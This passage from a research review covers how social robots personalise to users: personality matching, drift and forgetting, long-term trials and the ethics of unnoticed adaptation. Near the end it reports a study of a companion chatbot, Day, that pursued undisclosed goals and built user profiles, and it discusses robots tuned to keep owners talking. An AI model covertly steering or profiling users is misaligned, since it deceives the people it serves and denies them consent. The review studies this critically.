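One of those findings supports similarity and the other complementarity, but in both, people favoured the extraverted robot. Joosse and colleagues also found that participants trusted the extraverted robot more. Robert and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the studies they reviewed and suggest that it may reflect the social nature of the tasks. If so, an experiment with mostly extraverts will tend to support similarity, and one with mostly introverts will tend to support complementarity, even if participants' own personalities don't affect which robot they prefer.

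### Adding up the studies

Robert and colleagues conclude that matching generally improves how people see a robot and how much they like dealing with it, but that the results are inconsistent. Some experiments found no significant effect. The samples ranged from 18 to 86 people, mostly university students and staff, and mostly under 30. It is also hard to sort the studies into those that support similarity and those that support complementarity. One table in the review lists Tapus and Matarić under complementarity, although their participants stayed longer with the robot that resembled them.

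*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 13 studies with 980 people in total. The average correlation between matching and acceptance of the robot was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.43, which means that matching accounts for about 6% of the differences in how well people accept a robot. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so 0.24 is an average over quite different situations.

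Even this modest figure may be too high, because in two of the studies Esterwood and colleagues counted people's perception of the robot as similar to themselves as acceptance. They also list Tapus and Matarić under preference for a similar robot, although participants in that experiment rated only how much the robot resembled them. The average may therefore partly measure how well people recognize a robot whose personality matches their own.

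Esterwood and colleagues add that matching seems to matter more to older people. The correlation was significant in the two studies of people aged 45 to 64 but not in the five studies of younger adults. However, the interval for the younger group, −0.22 to 0.52, includes the older group's correlation of 0.24, so the two groups may not differ. The comparison also has no group over 64, although many people who live with companion robots are that old.

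A newer review, by Kabacińska and colleagues, found evidence for both hypotheses, though the evidence for complementarity was often confined to particular groups. In the experiment on distance, for example, extraverted women preferred the introverted robot's distance of 0.8 metres. The review included only studies in which people dealt with a robot directly, rather than watching a video of one, and found 56 on personality and attitudes. The reviewers rated 35 of these as low in quality and only 8 as high. Later experiments tend to support similarity. *Should I Be Introvert or Extrovert?* (2022) found support for it when 46 people compared pairs of robots, and Chai, Le and Li (2025), in *Human-Robot Trait Matching Effect*, report three experiments in which consumers appreciated robots whose warmth or competence matched their own.

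### Personality by prompt

Tapus and Matarić had to write and record every line for each personality. With a large language model, a designer can describe the personality in a few words and have the model write the lines. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) examines how robot personalities made this way affect people's motivation and performance. However, the most detailed recent test of matching used a text chatbot rather than a robot.

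Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 people plan a day trip to New York with one of three versions of a chatbot. Its instructions set all of the Big Five to low, medium or high (with emotional stability in place of neuroticism). When the researchers gave the model a personality questionnaire, it scored at the intended level 92% of the time. They then measured how closely each participant matched their chatbot:

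match = 1 − √(sum of squared differences on the five traits) / √80

Each of the five traits is scored from 1 to 5, so two scores can differ by at most 4, and the five squared differences can add up to at most 80. The match score ranges from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match.

The better the match, the more people trusted and liked the chatbot, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30 on all six measures, close to the figure from the meta-analysis. These correlations are consistent with a preference for similarity, but they could also arise because everyone prefers a moderate chatbot, including people who don't resemble it. Participants rated the medium chatbot highest on average, and it is also the closest match for most people. Someone with the average scores in this sample would match it at 0.80, the high version at 0.62 and the low version at 0.34.

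Rahman and Desai checked this by comparing people who had used the same version. Matching then explained a further 2.5% of the differences in trust, which was only just significant. It did not explain a significant amount of the differences in the other five measures. They note that a larger sample might have detected small effects. They also cite an earlier study of a text-based health assistant, in which matching the assistant's Big Five profile to the user's brought no significant benefit.

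The similarity hypothesis is plausible mainly for traits like extraversion, where neither end of the scale is a fault. The low version was low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability as well as extraversion, and hardly anyone wants a careless, unfriendly and anxious assistant, even if they have those traits themselves. A forgetful owner, for example, needs a robot that reminds her to take her tablets.

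### What a trait adds to a preference

A robot can also learn the style someone likes without modelling their personality. Axelsson, Churamani and colleagues (2022) tried something close to this in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises*. Twenty people talked to the humanoid robot Pepper about recent events, things they were grateful for and their accomplishments. In one round Pepper followed a fixed script, in another it responded to their facial expressions using a general model, and in another it used a model that kept adjusting to the individual's own expressions. The rounds came in random order, and participants were not told how they differed. On most measures people preferred the version that adjusted to them, even though it had no information about their personality traits.

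Users' personalities still affected how they saw the robot, but that doesn't show that a robot should infer personality traits. To find out, researchers would have to compare a robot that matches the user's traits with one that learns the user's preferred style directly, and none of the studies described here did so.

Sony gives each robot dog its own personality in a way that doesn't require assessing the owner's. According to *aibo's personality*, a Sony help page for the current model, the dog's personality develops from how the owner treats it and may shift if the owner's attitude changes. One aibo becomes clingy, while another becomes "wild" and pays little attention to anyone. The owner can check the dog's personality in an app.

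A trait has two possible advantages over a preference. It is available during the cold start, if the owner has filled in a questionnaire. It also applies to many settings, so a robot can use the fact that its owner is an introvert to guess the right volume, distance, speed and wording. But the robot could just as easily ask her whether she would like it to push her or go easy on her as ask whether she talks to a lot of people at parties. The recommender systems that Huang and colleagues propose can also guess many settings from a few, by using other people's preferences. Such a system keeps a list of numbers for each user that works rather like a set of unnamed traits, fitted to what people like in robots rather than to how they behave at parties.

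#### A quiet woman who wants a lively robot

A retired teacher who lives alone may say little but still enjoy some noise around the house. From her short answers, her robot infers that she is an introvert. This inference has some basis. When Ivaldi and colleagues had 56 adults assemble an object with a humanoid robot called iCub, more extraverted people talked to it more often and for longer. But they also warn that an introvert may talk less without being any less engaged.

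Even if the robot is right about her trait, it may be wrong about her preference. As a rough illustration, suppose that the correlation of 0.24 is between being an introvert and preferring a quiet robot, that half of all people are introverts, and that half prefer quiet robots. Then 62% of introverts prefer a quiet robot, so a robot that knows she is an introvert will guess her preference correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If it has to infer the trait from her conversation and gets it right three times out of four, that figure falls to 56%.

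Now suppose the robot lets her choose between the two manners, and that people pick the one they prefer four times out of five. The robot initially estimates a 62% chance that she prefers the quiet manner. After she picks the lively one once, that estimate falls to 29%, and after a second time to 9%. A robot with no information about her personality would have gone from 50% to 20% and then to 6%. Two choices almost erase the difference between the robots, and because she prefers the lively manner, the robot that used her trait was slightly less accurate throughout.

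This works only if the robot offers her the choice. If it treats "introvert" as a settled fact and always speaks quietly, her polite responses each day will seem to confirm its user model. The robot can easily test a narrow claim, such as that she prefers quiet greetings. A designer has less reason to have it retest a trait, because traits are supposed to be stable.

#### A trait inferred from age, gender or culture

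A robot with no questionnaire answers or conversations to learn from may still see that its user is an old woman. HARMONI already stores guesses about its users' age and gender. It does not use them to infer personality, but another designer could, by assuming that old women are gentle and reserved and that gentle, reserved people like a soft voice.

Each link in that chain loses information. Let's generously assume that age and gender together correlate with introversion at 0.2. If they affect her taste in robots only through that trait, their correlation with her taste is 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.05. Under the same assumptions as before, the robot would be right about 52% of the time. *Should I Be Introvert or Extrovert?* looked for demographic variables that would predict the similarity effect and found none.

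Culture is an even weaker basis for matching, because researchers have hardly studied most of the world. Esterwood and colleagues found no matching study that explicitly examined people from South or Central America, North Africa, the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa. Designers of a robot sold in those regions would have to rely on results from American, European and East Asian students, or on a stereotype.

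A designer can easily get the stereotype from a language model by asking what an elderly woman from a given country would like. Rahman and Desai cite research on the related practice of asking a model to play a person from a description. Models drifted towards gendered stereotypes about jobs, repeatedly giving women jobs as graphic designers or illustrators. They also fell back on stereotypical opinions when the description combined characteristics that seldom go together, and a quiet old woman who likes a loud robot may well be such a combination. Another study they cite found that such descriptions often explain little of the variation in people's answers to subjective questions.

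Stereotyping a user affects more than the robot's volume. If a robot soothes old women because of their age and sex, those who would have walked further with a demanding coach will not get one. Its errors with them will also all be towards gentleness, whereas a robot that misreads individuals at random will be too gentle with some and too demanding with others. An owner who tells the robot to speak up may correct only the volume. Unless the robot also stops applying the stereotype, it will keep standing too far away, speaking too slowly and never suggesting anything difficult.

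## Keeping the fit over months of use

Most of what a user wants from her robot changes more readily than her personality. She may enjoy its jokes in the first week and dread them by the fourth, or like a quiz in winter but find it a nuisance once she is busy in the garden. Personalisation is sustained only if it still suits her after the novelty effect has faded and keeps up with preference drift, meaning any change over time in what she wants.

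Researchers differ on how long a study must run to count as long-term. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) calls an interaction long-term once it has outlasted the novelty effect, the user's early interest in the robot. It reserves "life-long" for cases where the person changes a great deal, for example by growing up or by losing abilities in old age. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 studies and required only more than three sessions with the same users across three consecutive days, which a study can meet before the novelty wears off.

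### What novelty does to the evidence

In the first weeks, people respond to almost anything a new robot does, which misleads a robot trying to learn what they like. Suppose novelty adds 3 points to every rating in the first week and half as much in each week after that. Without novelty, an owner would rate jokes 5 out of 10 and quizzes 6. The robot tells jokes in week one and records an 8. It first offers quizzes in week four, when novelty adds only about 0.4, and records a 6.4. It then ranks jokes above quizzes only because it tried them first. Offering both activities every week would avoid this error, because novelty would raise both ratings equally.

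Interest can also recover after it fades. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned the users at six points. Their opinion of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If a learning robot grows more popular between its second month and its sixth, the reason may therefore be familiarity rather than learning.

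Dropouts can also raise the average rating. If five users rate a robot 6 out of 7 and five rate it 3, the average is 4.5. If three of the users who gave it a 3 then leave the study, the average rises to 5.1, although no one's rating has changed.

### Boredom, drift and bad moods

Suppose an owner who has enjoyed a quiz after supper for two months turns it down three evenings in a row. If she is in a low mood, she will probably turn down the radio and a chat too, and recover without any help from the robot. If she is bored with quizzes, she will still welcome other activities and will like quizzes again after a break. If her preferences have drifted, perhaps because a new neighbour comes round for cards and she now gets enough games, a break won't renew her interest in the quiz.

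The robot can tell these apart only by trying something. It could offer the radio the same evening, and if she accepts, a bad mood becomes less likely. It could also drop the quiz for two weeks and then offer it again. Both tests are weak, because she might accept the radio out of politeness or the quiz out of curiosity, and the second test is slow. But a robot that guesses may mistake a bad mood for drift and throw away two months of good evidence, or miss real drift and keep offering a quiz she no longer wants.

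### Learning when someone wants a change

Baraka and Veloso (2015), in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, included boredom in their user model. Their mobile service robot, CoBot, chooses one of several light animations each time it visits someone, who then rates the visit. Baraka and Veloso describe three kinds of user.

- The "conservative" has one favourite animation and likes an occasional surprise. Her ratings stay high for a certain number of visits and then sink towards the middle of the scale. She dislikes surprises that come too early.
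- The "consistent but fatigable" user has several favourites. He wants a long run of one, then a long run of another, and no surprises.
- The "erratic" user doesn't mind which animation she gets as long as it changes. On every visit there is the same probability *p* that she wants something new, so a run should last 1/*p* visits on average. If *p* is 0.08, that is 12.5 visits.

With a conservative user, CoBot shows every animation at least ten times in random order and treats the one with the highest average rating as her favourite. It then repeats the favourite while tracking a moving average of her ratings. When the average starts to fall, it shows a surprise, records how long the run of repeats lasted and goes back to the favourite. After enough runs, it can estimate the shortest and longest run she enjoys. In simulations with eight animations and a user who tired after 20 to 30 visits,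 its estimate of the average run length was off by 3.5%.

Showing each of eight animations ten times takes 80 visits, or 16 working weeks at one visit a day, and a real person would have to rate the animation each time. The simulated users also followed the researchers' profiles exactly, so the result shows that the method works for people who fit those profiles, but not whether real people do.

Baraka and Veloso assume that CoBot already knows which kind of user it has, perhaps because the person has picked the description that fits her best. A robot could in principle infer the profile by checking which one best predicts her ratings. Suppose it shows a surprise after a long run, and the conservative profile predicts a rating of 8 while the fatigable profile predicts 4. Her ratings typically vary by 2 points (one standard deviation). If she rates the surprise 7, that rating is about 2.7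 times as likely under the conservative profile as under the fatigable one. Three such ratings together would be 20 times as likely, which is fairly convincing. But if a surprise is due only every 25 visits, the robot needs 75 visits to collect three ratings.

Drift is a harder problem for this approach, because the settings in each profile never change. If a conservative user permanently stops liking her favourite, the robot will interpret her falling ratings as boredom, surprise her, and then bring the old favourite back.

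### How fast to forget

To follow drift, a robot has to trust old evidence less than new evidence. Exponential forgetting does this by multiplying the weight of every past observation by the same factor after each session. With a factor of 0.9, an observation ten sessions old counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a new one. The robot doesn't even need to keep the old ratings, because a running estimate gives the same result:

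new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest rating

Suppose an owner's ratings of the evening quiz average 8, with a standard deviation of 2, and the robot has correctly estimated that she would give the radio a 6. The robot offers whichever activity has the higher estimated rating. The table compares three factors when she gives the quiz a 2 on one bad evening and when her real liking for it drops to 4 and stays there.

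| Factor per session | Weight of a rating ten sessions old | Fall in the estimate after one bad evening | Quizzes before the robot switches after a real change | Usual random error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 3 points | 2 | 1.15 points |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.6 points | 7 | 0.46 points |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 points | 69 | 0.14 points |

With a factor of 0.5, the robot reacts to a real change almost at once, but a single bad evening lowers the estimate to 5 and the robot stops offering her the quiz. With 0.99, it keeps offering the quiz after a bad evening, but after a real change it offers 69 unwanted quizzes before it stops. With 0.9, it offers seven, which takes a week at one a night and nearly two months at one every Sunday. No factor is both quick and steady, because the robot can't tell from one low rating whether more will follow.

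Designers can reduce the trade-off by using different factors for different kinds of information. The robot should never forget its owner's name, but her preferred volume might fade over months, and her mood should fade overnight. A robot can also keep both a fast estimate and a slow one, similar to the short-term and long-term models that Huang and colleagues propose. When the two differ for several sessions, the robot can ask her whether she has had enough of quizzes, which takes her a few seconds and spares her a week of unwanted offers.

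Facts about a user can go out of date, just as ratings can. In *Back to School*, Ligthart, de Droog and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that helped children with maths before and after a long break. They suspected that some of what it remembered about the children was no longer current.

Forgetting also helps the robot return to options it has stopped trying. Without new ratings, the estimate for an option stays the same, but the evidence behind it shrinks. After ten sessions without a quiz, ten earlier ratings count as only three and a half. The low estimate for the quiz is then less certain, so a robot that uses Thompson sampling, the bandit method described earlier, is more likely to try it again.

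Without such retries, a robot can get stuck, as Amazon's home robot Astro did. According to Lee, Atrash and colleagues, in *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to be near people*, its first version waited in whichever room people had used it most at that hour. Being there led people to use it there, which raised the room's score, so the robot stayed in the same one or two rooms. Customers complained that it sometimes kept an empty room company. The new version picks rooms at random with these probabilities:

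chance of a room = (1 − ε) × its share of past use + ε / number of rooms

Suppose a home has five rooms, and 90% of past use was in the kitchen and 10% in the living room. With ε at 0.2, Astro goes to the kitchen 76% of the time, the living room 12%, and each of the other three rooms 4%. Those occasional visits would let it detect that its owner has started spending her mornings in the spare room. The new version spent more time near people in a trial with Amazon employees, though only five homes gave usable behavioural data. It also left empty rooms and turned to face people, so the improvement can't be attributed to exploration alone.

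### A snack robot with a memory

The best-known experiment on personalisation over months took place in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University in 2011. A wheeled robot called Snackbot delivered free snacks to 21 people, each for about two months (Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2012, *Personalization in HRI*). For roughly the first four visits, the robot made the same kind of small talk with everyone, about baseball, the weather or the snack. After that, nine people also heard remarks about details in the robot's records, such as how often they had ordered the same snack, how many deliveries they had missed, or how many times the robot had broken down in front of them. The other 12 heard only small talk. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from prepared scripts.

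People in the personalised group began to tell the robot more about themselves. Their unprompted disclosures rose from 0.26 to 0.68 per visit, compared with 0.25 in the other group. They also complimented it more often, gave it more presents, including a battery, and were more willing to help when Snackbot asked for favours, such as ideas for a building tour. The share of people who stood upright to talk to the robot held steady in the personalised group but fell from 66% to 39% in the group without personal remarks. Lee and colleagues take leaning on the door frame as a sign of lower attention, though it might also mean that people had relaxed.

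Over the two months, people in the personalised group had an average of fewer than six personalised visits, and a typical visit lasted just over a minute. The experiment therefore tested about six minutes of personalised conversation per person, spread over several weeks. The robot also took one or two more speaking turns per visit with this group, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may have done better just because it spoke more. They assigned the two versions of the robot by hallway instead of by person to stop people overhearing the other version, so friendly colleagues in one hallway could have affected the result.

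Satisfaction was similar in both groups, at 6.05 out of 7 with personal remarks and 6.22 without. Getting free snacks from a robot pleased people in either case, which left little room for a difference. One person felt awkward when Snackbot remarked on a long run of peanut butter cups, because it made them the one "eating junk food every day". Snackbot recorded orders but did not estimate how people felt about hearing them mentioned, so it could not learn from that reaction.

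### Eighteen weeks on a treadmill

Many heart patients stop attending rehabilitation, even though they have a stronger reason than office workers to keep going. *Personalised socially assistive robot for cardiac rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-and-a-half-year comparison of three versions of an outpatient programme at a clinic in Bogotá. The programme runs for 18 weeks, with two sessions a week. In the first version, sensors monitored the patients without a robot. In the second, a small humanoid robot called NAO stood in front of the treadmill, encouraged the patient, corrected their posture and asked how hard the exercise felt. In the third, NAO also recognised patients, recalled how their last session had gone and tracked their attendance.

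This design separates the effect of having a robot from the effect of personalising it, which few studies do. A separate paper, *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World* (Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues, 2021), found that patients with the generic robot attended more reliably and improved their cardiovascular functioning faster than those in the conventional programme. But the robot had only 24 lines of encouragement for 36 sessions, and the researchers expected patients to tire of the repetition.

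Personalisation brought further benefits during high-intensity training and helped keep patients motivated and engaged, as measured by their gaze and social behaviour towards the robot. But a personalised robot can also fail in ways a generic one can't, such as greeting someone by the wrong name. NAO had to recognise people by itself in a busy clinic, and when its sensors or recognition failed, patients thought less of it and found it less useful. Patients still liked the idea of personalisation, so Irfan and colleagues recommend weighing its benefits against these failures.

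The results come from the 26 of 43 patients who finished, an average of fewer than nine per version. The 40% dropout rate is within the usual range for cardiac rehabilitation, but the results leave out the patients whose experience would be most useful for judging whether a robot can keep people from quitting.

### Asking for personalisation is not testing it

Older adults and their caregivers ask for personalisation. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) reports on 90 participants in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Of these, 32 were older people who had a robot at home for two to six weeks, and the others were relatives and professional caregivers. The researchers interviewed everyone at the start, in the middle and at the end. Personalisation and interactivity were the most important of the six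 factors they identified.

The robot in these homes spoke reminders that caregivers had typed into an app, including at least three a day for meals. It made sounds when stroked but couldn't respond to speech. People could adjust its voice, but this is customisation rather than personalisation. Their wish for more personalisation is good evidence of what they missed, but not that they would have been happier or kept the robot longer with it. Some of them may have wanted a robot that could respond to speech. The fieldwork dates from late 2022, and current language models make such a robot much easier to build.

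Few studies have compared a personalised robot with a generic one over months. Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues (2026), in *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care*, cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials of robots in long-term care, none of which used personalisation. Ramnauth (2025), in *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy*, observes that much of what researchers know comes from short experiments in laboratories and clinics. She ran her own studies outside the laboratory for that reason, but even these lasted from several days to a month.

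### When ability declines too

Dementia complicates every part of this because a person's memory, speech and preferences all change unpredictably. If a woman with dementia stops answering the evening quiz, the robot has to consider difficulty as well as mood, boredom and drift. She may still enjoy quizzes but find this one too hard. If so, dropping it would take away something she likes when easier questions would have been enough.

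Exponential forgetting works poorly when a user declines steadily. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate runs about nine sessions behind. If the level of difficulty she can manage falls by a tenth of a level per session, the robot's estimate stays nearly a full level too high for as long as the decline lasts, and she keeps failing. A shorter memory reduces the lag, but it would also make the robot react to day-to-day variation in her performance, such as a bad morning. A better model would estimate the rate of decline as well as the current level, and use both to set the difficulty of the next session. Valentine and colleagues found no robot that predicts decline in this way.

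Existing systems can be sorted into four groups. Most robots in long deployments had no user model. In one trial with 415 people, the robotic seal Paro engaged people only slightly more than a plush toy did. Other robots had a fixed profile, such as a collection of music tied to the person's memories, which staff or relatives prepared in advance. A third group adapted during a session and then discarded what they learned. Very few carried a model from one session to the next. One of these, Nadine, kept a memory of its conversations with cognitively impaired residents over 29 sessions.

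Valentine and colleagues looked for a closed loop, in which each session updates the user model and the model guides later sessions. They found no published system that does this for progressive decline, although most of the parts exist. For example, sensors in more than 250 homes learned each resident's normal patterns over three to five years and detected decline one to two years before doctors diagnosed it. A robot with such a baseline could change its whole approach as well as its difficulty level. The review cites a suggestion that structured prompts suit early dementia and emotional companionship suits later stages, but no system yet manages the transition. By the later stages, the person may be unable to understand what the robot has learned about her, or to consent to it.

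Comparing scores before and after also fails to show whether a robot is helping someone whose memory is declining. Suppose a woman would lose 6 points on a memory test in a year without help, but loses 4 with a well-adapted robot. Her score still falls, though the robot helped. Valentine and colleagues propose measuring the rate of decline instead, along with how closely the robot's choices match a clinician's advice and how much independence the person keeps. They also favour single-case designs, in which researchers follow one person closely through periods with and without the treatment. With her family's agreement, the woman's robot could alternate weekly between its learned settings and its default ones. This would show whether the learned settings still help her, which researchers couldn't learn from an average over 50 other people.

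### Does personalisation keep people engaged?

Adapting to individual users probably helps somewhat to keep them engaged in some settings. The snack robot and the treadmill robot both held people's attention better when they used information about the user, and children whose robot remembered them for two months were more eager to continue. The month-long autism study also found steady engagement, but it had no comparison group with a generic robot. All of these studies were small, and none followed people for a year.

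Comparing results across studies can't isolate the effect of adaptation. Valentine and colleagues describe the home robot Jibo, which did not adapt and was used less over time in deployments of up to a year. They also describe RoBoHoN, whose owners received content chosen for their interests and stayed attached to the robot for up to six months. This difference can't be confidently attributed to the content, because the robots also differed in their bodies, functions and owners.

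The rest of a user's life matters at least as much. In *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022) gave a reading companion to 14 families for four weeks one summer. How much the children used it depended on holidays, visits from relatives, other activities and how involved their parents were. In a study with nine people per group, two badly timed holidays could hide a real effect or create a false one.

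Variety is a subtler confound, because a robot that uses its memory has something new to say at each visit, while a generic robot soon repeats itself. People may be responding to new material rather than to material about them. Ligthart and colleagues partly dealt with this in their two-month study by giving the other children generic lines of the same length. For settings such as timing and volume, researchers could go further and give some users a robot that follows a different user's model. It would change as often as a personalised robot but wouldn't be fitted to the person using it. If people stayed just as engaged with it, variety would be the more likely cause of their engagement.

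Engagement may also be the wrong thing to measure. Astro's designers began with usage partly because it is easy to record, and they ended up with a robot waiting in empty rooms. People can also pay less attention to a robot because it has become part of the household, which does not mean the robot has failed. *Robots in the Wild* followed 30 households with Roomba vacuum cleaners for six months and needed special methods to uncover routines that people were no longer conscious of. A coaching robot is better judged by whether its user can still manage the stairs. Jibo was meant to get older adults talking to other people, so if an owner uses it less in the sixth month because she is visiting her neighbour, the drop in usage is a sign of success.

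## Adaptation that the user does not notice

A robot that keeps adapting for months can end up behaving quite differently from when it was new without its owner noticing. Unnoticed adaptation is personalisation whose signals, changes or aims the user is unaware of. For example, a robot might gradually speak more softly in the evenings. Its owner may not know the signal it learns from, which is how quickly she answers, or may not have noticed the change in its volume. Or she may know about both but misunderstand the aim, thinking the robot is being considerate when its designer set it to keep her talking for longer.

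A user may know how her robot's behavior has changed, which signals it uses, or what the change is for, without knowing the other two. An ElliQ owner will almost certainly notice that her robot speaks up at some moments and stays quiet at others, but she may never have heard of the availability score behind it. Someone who has read the manual may know which signals her robot uses and still not notice that it now stands further away. The aim is usually the hardest to discover, because a soft voice sounds the same whether it is meant to calm her or to keep her in her chair.

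### Why small steps escape notice

A robot might back away from its owner's chair by an average of 2 mm a day, while furniture and feet also make its stopping position vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 5 cm. Even if the owner measured the distance perfectly, she would find the robot further back than the day before only 51% of the time. After 50 days the robot would have moved back 10 cm on average, and she would find it further back than on the first day 92% of the time. Without measurements, though, she would have to remember where the robot stood seven weeks earlier.

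A robot's adaptation can go unnoticed without anyone intending it to. Policy gradient learning changes the robot's behavior in small steps, and slow forgetting keeps its estimates steady, so both make changes harder to notice. Omissions are even harder to notice, such as when the robot stops telling a joke, because there is no new behavior to see.

Users also adapt to their robots, so when conversation gets easier over the weeks, they can't readily tell which side has changed. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, nine of the 19 people interviewed after 14 days with a companion agent said they had adapted their wording or approach to how it responded. One spent more and more time writing messages in as few words as possible.

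### What people notice

Few experiments have tested whether people notice a robot adapting to them, and the most relevant ones lasted minutes rather than months. In *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), 26 people looked after the humanoid robot iCub, which played a toddler, in two 12-minute sessions. iCub had a comfort level that rose when people touched it, faced it or showed it toys, and fell when they ignored it. If the level fell too far, iCub called for attention. In one session it then adjusted to the person, so that its comfort fell more slowly with a less attentive caretaker, while in the other its settings stayed fixed. The participants did not know that the robot would adapt in only one session.

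When asked what had differed between the sessions, 27% of participants said nothing had. Another 46% said iCub was more interactive in the second session, but half of them had the fixed version second. A further 23% thought they had learned to interact better. People felt closer to the robot the longer they spent with it, whichever version they had. Yet the share of time iCub spent interacting with them differed significantly between the versions, and with the adaptive one people kept interacting even while they worked on a number puzzle. Adaptation can therefore affect people who cannot report it. The adaptation here was also very slight, because iCub reached a threshold only 1.4 times per session on average and so had few chances to adjust.

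Users of a feeding robot, by contrast, did notice it adapting. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that monitored people's facial expressions, head movements and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusted how fast it approached and where it stopped. The 26 participants, none of whom had motor impairments, also tried a version that did not adapt. Nobody told them that either robot was adapting. In 13 of the 15 relevant comments, participants said they felt in control because the robot seemed to respond to them. One said that when they reacted, "it just changes how it acts".

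Users may therefore notice adaptation even when a robot learns from involuntary signals. But this robot responded during the meal, soon after the reaction that caused the change, and people pay close attention to a utensil heading for their face. The participants also had a fixed version to compare it with. The owner of a companion robot has only one robot, which may take weeks to respond to her. Gupta and colleagues counted only the comments on each theme, so their figures don't show how many of the 26 participants noticed.

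*For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) asked separately about different kinds of awareness. A robot tutor taught some Japanese to 40 people, one at a time, then criticised their pronunciation and handwriting while another person sat about two metres away. It gave half of the participants the criticism aloud. With the others, it first looked for the bystander, then turned its body and screen away from that person and displayed the criticism silently.

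| What participants reported | Adapting robot | Fixed robot |
|---|---|---|
| It looked around before the feedback | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Its behaviour changed during the feedback | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| It noticed the other person | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The robot was adapting to a situation rather than to an individual user, and few adaptations are easier to notice. Even so, eight of the 20 people who saw it were unsure whether the robot had noticed anyone or denied that it had. One wrote that it turned its face "for no reason". Others worked out that it was keeping the feedback private, although Nilgar and colleagues did not count how many.

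The nine people who reported a change in the fixed robot may have been right, because its script had turned from teaching words to insulting their handwriting. Some of them mentioned the sarcasm, which was not the change the researchers meant. The gap between 15 and nine could also be due to chance, so asking people whether a robot has changed is a poor test of whether they noticed its adaptation.

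People also perceive adaptation when there is little of it. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (Laban, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-term experiment in which people talked about themselves to a robot with little ability to adapt. Participants said that it seemed to get to "know them" over time. Whether an owner feels that her robot has learned about her is weak evidence of whether it has.

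### How people react when told

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that pursued a goal in each conversation without telling them. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually revealed Day's instructions, its strategies and the profiles it had built of each person. Some participants felt empowered by what they learned, while others were disenchanted.

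People had noticed many of the chatbot Day's strategies without knowing the goal behind them. They sometimes felt pushed when it kept asking how something had made them feel, and they thought it was taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. People might react more strongly to learning that a robot in their living room had been studying how they sit.

Telling people about adaptation also changes how they judge it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles in two online experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. They told some participants that an AI was watching their faces through the webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty, but there was no such AI. People who believed in it expected to do better, and in the second experiment they also rated their performance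 higher afterwards, although they made no fewer errors. A robot that announces "I've learned what you like" may please its owner whether or not it has learned anything. To study how people feel about real adaptation, researchers would need a control group that hears the same announcement about a robot that does not adapt.

### The argument from consent

The ethical objection to unnoticed adaptation has four premises:

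1. A robot's adaptation influences its user.
2. People can accept or refuse an influence only if they know of it.
3. Gradual adaptation based on involuntary signals tends to go unnoticed.
4. Agreeing to a microphone or camera does not cover everything the robot later infers from it.

If all four are true, the user has not consented to this kind of adaptation, so it needs some other justification. The lack of consent does not make it wrong. For example, nobody thinks people should wake someone who has fallen asleep to ask before turning down the radio for her.

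Adaptation influences people because a robot that learns from reward keeps whatever behaviour gets the reactions it is rewarded for. Some of these influences are trivial. If a robot learns to pause half a second longer before it speaks, this probably has little effect on its owner. A trivial adaptation needs less justification, but designers should judge the accumulated change rather than each step. For example, a robot that moves 2 mm further away each day will be 73 cm further away after a year.

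A better objection to the claim that consent requires knowledge is that people adapt to one another without saying so. A good neighbour learns to speak louder to someone who is hard of hearing, to avoid politics, and to save requests for when the other person is cheerful. She doesn't announce this, and it would be odd if she did. But people know from experience roughly how neighbours adapt, and they do the same in return. By continuing the friendship, they accept this familiar practice rather than each adjustment. An owner could likewise agree in advance that her robot will adapt to her.

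Such general consent covers only what the user could reasonably expect, and she does not have a lifetime's experience of robots on which to base her expectations. A robot can also record her reactions all day without tiring, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward that a company chose. The fact that friends also adapt to each other does not justify this, just as it would not excuse a neighbour who took notes on someone's moods every evening and passed them to a salesman.

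Another objection is that knowing about an influence does not remove it. Shoppers know why the supermarket puts chocolate beside the till, and they buy it anyway. This is true, but the premise is only that people need knowledge in order to refuse, not that knowledge is enough. The objection does apply to designers who think a notice is enough, since the owner also needs a practical way to refuse. Feeling in control is not enough either. People felt in control of the feeding robot that Gupta and colleagues describe, although they gave it no commands and nobody had told them it was adapting.

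The premise that users don't notice gradual adaptation has the weakest evidence. The iCub experiment supports it, but the feeding robot shows that people do notice adaptation when the responses are quick and visible. For slow changes at home, the premise rests mostly on arithmetic like the example of the retreating robot. A six-month trial in which researchers regularly asked owners what had changed could disprove it.

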